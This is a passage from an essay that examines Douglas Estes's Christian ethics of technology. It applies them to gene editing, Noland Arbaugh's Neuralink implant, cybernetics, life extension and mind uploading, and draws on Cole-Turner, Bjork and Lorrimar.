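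He could accept that half and still reject the other. Tools often affect the people who use them. A smoker chooses each cigarette, and the cigarettes still damage his lungs. Estes's wording leaves room for choice, since people "commit" to technology and consign their own bodies to it. If he wrote the passage as a warning, as the reviewer suspects, he must have thought readers could still act on it. But he also writes that by the singularity "we will have consigned our bodies", as though nobody will refuse.

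The smoker's case is also easier than the one Estes describes. Cigarettes may give him a craving, but he can still judge that he ought to stop. Someone whose implants had changed how she thinks would have to use her altered mind to decide whether to accept the next implant or remove the last one. She might be content with the result partly because of what the implants had done to her. Estes wants to still take personal responsibility into account, and most of hers would lie in the early decisions, made before the implants changed her judgment.

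## Where Estes draws lines on enhancement, uploading and longer life

Estes's advice comes down to four rules, the first of which concerns motive. In a line that Ted Lewis quotes in Mennonite World Review, Estes writes that Christians who resist a technology should do so "because it is wrong, not just because we are uncomfortable." This is a useful check on people who dislike anything new, but it doesn't specify what makes a technology wrong. Discomfort may help people find out. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's disgust at human cloning reflected something they knew but could not fully put into words. Disgust has often misled people too, and Estes's "not just" seems to leave room for treating it as a reason to examine a technology more closely.

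Estes also wants people to weigh a technology's consequences before they build it. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer cites this advice from pages 77 and 78 of *Braving the Future* and adds that nobody can foresee every use. Estes also expects people to misuse every new technology, so if the prospect of misuse were enough to rule one out, it would rule out all of them. He would need to say how much misuse is too much.

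The other two rules come from his 2018 interview with Christianity Today. The first is that Christians should start discussing a technology before it arrives, because he thinks the discussion of many recent inventions began only after their launch. The second is that individual Christians may refuse a technology. Someone who has prayed and decided against it has "the freedom in Christ not to do that". Estes does not ask such a person for an argument, which seems to conflict with his rule about discomfort. The two are consistent if the rule about discomfort applies to people who want to stop a technology for everybody, and the freedom applies only to a person's own use.

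### What a free society can refuse

American airports started using facial recognition between Estes's writing his book and giving the interview. He said the technology had an 85 percent success rate on the first trial. Since a traveller can hardly refuse alone, Estes relies on citizens refusing together, though he admits that this would be difficult.

Estes's precedent is a modest one, because the outcry over airport body scanners changed the machines but passengers still walk through them. Jacques Ellul, whose absence from the book surprised Lewis, would have expected this result. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul argued that when one method is measurably more efficient than the others, modern people adopt it without really choosing it. If Ellul was right, early discussion may improve the details of a technology but will rarely stop it.

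Ellul's view is too strong as a general law. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, so a democracy can give up even a large and productive technology. But enhancement may be harder to refuse than nuclear power. A clerk whose colleagues have all improved their memories has to compete with them for promotion. She is free in Christ to decline the treatment, but she could lose the job if she does. Estes holds that the individual still decides, whatever the pressure, though the decision would be hard for her.

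### Gene editing

Estes gives gene editing, the subject of the book's third chapter, as an example of a technology to discuss early. According to Christianity Today's summary, the 2017 podcast discussed why Christians may be willing to modify their children genetically. This prediction does not amount to approval, but it is plausible, since parents who already vaccinate their children may find it hard to turn down an edit that would spare a child a serious disease.

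The freedom to refuse works badly for embryo editing. An adult who declines an implant decides for herself, but parents decide for a child who cannot yet pray about it or object, whether they edit the embryo or not. If they do, she may pass the change on to her own children. Estes's emphasis on personal responsibility leaves the whole decision to the parents, and his general rules don't tell them what they owe the child.

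In November 2018, a month after the interview, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Estes's rule about consequences counts heavily against this edit, because it carried unknown risks and doctors already had ways to keep the father's HIV from his children. The rule would count for much less against a safe edit, and the four rules don't clearly settle whether parents could use one to prevent a fatal illness or to add ten centimetres to a son's height.

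### Whether therapy and enhancement need different rules

Many people would tell those parents that the first edit is therapy and the second is enhancement. ISCAST (2025), an Australian organisation for Christians interested in science, discusses restorative and enhancement technologies separately in a paper on transhumanism. Estes does not use the distinction in the 2018 interview. His principle that technology is good when it amplifies something good covers enhancement as well as healing, since a surgeon with steadier hands than any unenhanced person's would save more patients.

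The American theologian Ronald Cole-Turner doubts that the distinction between therapy and enhancement can settle moral questions at all. In *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation*, an episode of the Christian Transhumanist Podcast, Redding and Cole-Turner (2017) compare it to the older distinction between redemption and glorification. Redemption resembles therapy because God restores people to the state from which they fell, while glorification resembles enhancement because God takes them far above any state they have ever had. Christians hope for both, so they can hardly object to a change merely because it goes beyond what is normal. Cole-Turner also says that the "normal" state to which therapy returns people may never have existed.

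Christians' hope that God will do something for them doesn't imply that people may do it for themselves, and Cole-Turner seems well aware of this. According to The BTS Center's *Prophets of the Digital Divine*, he considers the transformation transhumanists seek limited compared with the union with God that Christians expect, and he denies that engineering can solve humanity's problems. His comparison rebuts one bad argument against enhancement but doesn't give anyone a reason to be enhanced.

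The distinction between therapy and enhancement can still help people judge risk. A dying woman can reasonably accept an experimental drug that might kill her, but a healthy woman who took the same drug to sharpen her memory would be reckless. Estes could use the distinction this way under his rule about consequences without treating enhancement as wrong in itself.

### Noland Arbaugh's brain implant

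In his fifth chapter, Estes discusses brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a computer. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive one from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Arbaugh, a Christian from Arizona, lost the use of his arms and legs in a swimming accident in 2016. In Christianity Today's *Meet the Christian Cyborg Who Named His Brain Chip Eve* (2025), he describes how the device has changed his life. When he imagines a movement, the implant sends the signals from his brain to a computer, and the cursor moves. He can play chess and talk to people on social media.

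Estes's rules seem to support Arbaugh's decision to get the implant. Unease about a chip in someone's head is no reason to deny a paralysed man the use of a computer. Arbaugh was free to refuse, although he applied jokingly, over the phone with a friend, and wrote on the form that he wanted an Iron Man suit. He also doesn't treat the implant as a replacement for God. He prayed over the surgeons and nurses before the anaesthetic, and has since asked himself whether, after eight years of paralysis, he will "now turn away from God because I don't need him anymore". Turning away for that reason would be very close to the self-reliance Estes warns against in transhumanism.

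Arbaugh doesn't know how the implant may be changing his brain and thinks it could take five or ten years to find out. He has also let Neuralink do whatever it wants with his data, which doesn't worry him because he does nothing bad on his computer. But brain signals could one day reveal more than his browsing history. The benefit still seems worth the risk for someone who otherwise needs help with almost everything.

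Suppose a healthy office worker wants the same implant. At present she would undergo brain surgery to do what she can already do with a mouse. Under Estes's rule about consequences, she should wait, but only because the operation is risky and the gain small. Engineers may change both, and Musk wants them to. Christianity Today's *Neural Implants* (2024) describes Neuralink's aim as connecting people to computers and artificial intelligence, and Arbaugh finds the idea of cybernetic enhancement exciting. If the surgery became safe and the implant much more useful, Estes's rules would allow the worker to have it, provided she wanted it for something good and did not make an idol of it.

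Arbaugh suggests a firmer limit than any of the four rules. He doesn't want anyone to be able to control people's thoughts, or to dictate what they see, hear or do by writing to their brains. In January 2025 his implant could only send data out, so he didn't yet face this problem. But he also hopes future devices will put new languages into people's heads, which would surely mean writing to the brain. He therefore seems to care about who is in control rather than which way the data travels, and that test would apply to both the paralysed patient and the office worker.

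### Biohacking, nanotechnology and cybernetics

Biohackers alter their own bodies, often outside any clinic, for instance by putting a chip under the skin. Estes told Christianity Today that there had been nothing like it before, but that society "will absorb that the same way it's always absorbed everything else." He wants to reassure anxious Christians and remind them that God does not change. But this is little help to someone deciding whether to implant a chip. Societies have absorbed terrible things, including slavery, so the fact that people will get used to biohacking doesn't show that they should.

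The seventh chapter is about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Lewis cites blending nanoscale devices into human brains as an example of the philosophical questions the book raises, but he doesn't report where Estes would draw the line. A device's size can hardly matter morally, since a machine too small to see raises the same questions as Arbaugh's implant. It also adds the problem that its owner might be unable to find or remove it.

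Estes has written two things about cybernetics that are hard to reconcile. In the last chapter of *Braving the Future*, he warns that people who exchange their bodies for synthetic ones may end up barely human. In his 2022 chapter "Postdigital Humans", he argues that technological progress amplifies people's humanness, because their capability and agency grow with it. By that standard, Arbaugh's implant made him more fully human. Estes may have changed his mind between the two, or he may think that machinery amplifies humanness up to a point and then erodes it. If agency is what counts, that point would come when a device started making its owner's decisions, which is close to Arbaugh's limit.

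*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), published in *Christian Bioethics*, draws the line elsewhere. It treats a human person as bound up with a living animal made of organic parts. Someone who replaced enough of those parts with inorganic ones would kill the animal, and the person would then enter the state that many Christians believe lies between death and resurrection. The article argues that the surgeon could not call this death an unintended side effect, because rebuilding the person in this way means deliberately taking the animal apart. This line is much clearer than Estes's, and it does not rule out cochlear implants or artificial legs. But the argument persuades only people who accept that the person dies when the animal does, which many transhumanists deny.

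### Longer life

Estes welcomes technology that heals, and Lewis reports that Estes looks forward to many improvements in the quality of life. Lewis also mentions medical advances that might extend life "even toward immortality" as a challenge to theology, but neither Lewis nor The Gospel Coalition's reviewer records an age or a treatment at which Estes would stop. Estes's general principles don't set a limit either, since it is hard to see why curing a woman's heart disease would be good when she is 60 but wrong when she is 160.

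*Will Transhumanism Solve Death?* (Bjork, 2020) is more definite. Russell Bjork, a computer scientist at Gordon College, a Christian college, considers fighting disease a form of obedience to God, and he notes that average lifetimes rose by more than 60 percent in about a century. But he thinks medicine only postpones death, since even a cure for ageing would leave accidents, murder and war. A simple calculation supports him. A person who never aged but had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year from other causes would have about a 37 percent chance of living another thousand years, and almost no chance of living another ten thousand.

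Bjork's theological objection is that humanity has a deeper problem than death, because people are already "dead in relationship to our Creator". He argues by analogy that a doctor would deserve blame for giving aspirin for the pain of a curable but fatal illness and leaving the illness untreated. In Genesis, God bars Adam and Eve from the tree of life after they disobey, and Bjork sees mercy in that judgment because he thinks living forever while estranged from God would be hell. Estes edited a scholarly collection on the tree of life in 2020 and contributed a chapter on the tree's place in the book of Revelation, according to his New College of Florida faculty page, *Dr. Douglas Estes*.

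The aspirin comparison is a sound objection to wanting endless life as a substitute for God. It doesn't count against a believer who wants to live another century, because a patient can take aspirin and also have the operation. Bjork accepts medicine on much the same terms, so his argument limits what Christians should hope to gain from a longer life without settling how long that life should be.

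### Uploading and the resurrection

Mind uploading would be a more radical way to avoid death. In *Transcendence*, one of Estes's film examples, friends transfer a dying scientist's mind to a computer. Estes's warning about synthetic bodies concerns people who still have some kind of body, so it does not settle what he would think of a mind without one. His remark to Noreen Herzfeld that theologians overemphasise embodiment and should return to the soul makes the question harder. If the soul makes a person who she is, he would have to say whether it goes with the upload, which engineers could not verify.

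The theologian Victoria Lorrimar starts from the body instead. In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019), she responds to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly." Lorrimar replies that people think with the help of their physical bodies. They call affection warm because an embrace warms them, and they speak of prices going up because they have watched water rise in a glass. Much abstract thought grows out of experiences like these, as do stories and worship, which involve gesture and movement as well as ideas. She concludes that any mind a computer might have could not really be human, because "human minds come in human bodies."

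Lorrimar reports supporters' reply that an uploaded mind could have a simulated body, with simulated warmth. It would also remember its old body, much as people who go deaf late in life usually keep their speech. She thinks new ways of living in the world might even enrich thought. Her argument shows that an upload would probably think differently, perhaps more so as the years passed, but it may still be the same person.

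Lorrimar, who does not say that theology forbids uploading, observes that the immortal, imperishable resurrection body Paul describes in 1 Corinthians 15 would also differ radically from our present bodies. So Christians can't reject uploading simply because it would change people too much. The problem of copying is a better reason for doubt. If a machine scanned a woman's brain without harming it and started a perfect copy, she would still be in her original body, and she would still die. Destroying her brain during the scan would leave only the copy, but it's not obvious that this would save her.

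Bjork also challenges the Christian transhumanist Micah Redding, who has argued that technology will bring about the resurrection, by asking what happens to everyone who died before the technology existed. Christians expect God to raise them too, including people such as Bronze Age shepherds, who left no data.

Estes maintains in "Sin and the Cyborg" that technology cannot cure sin. If he is right, uploaded people would keep their greed and cruelty and have far longer to act on them. Arbaugh has more reason than most people to want a new body, and when his interviewer asked him about the resurrection, he said that he did want a perfect one. He added, "But even more, I want this desire for sin to be gone."
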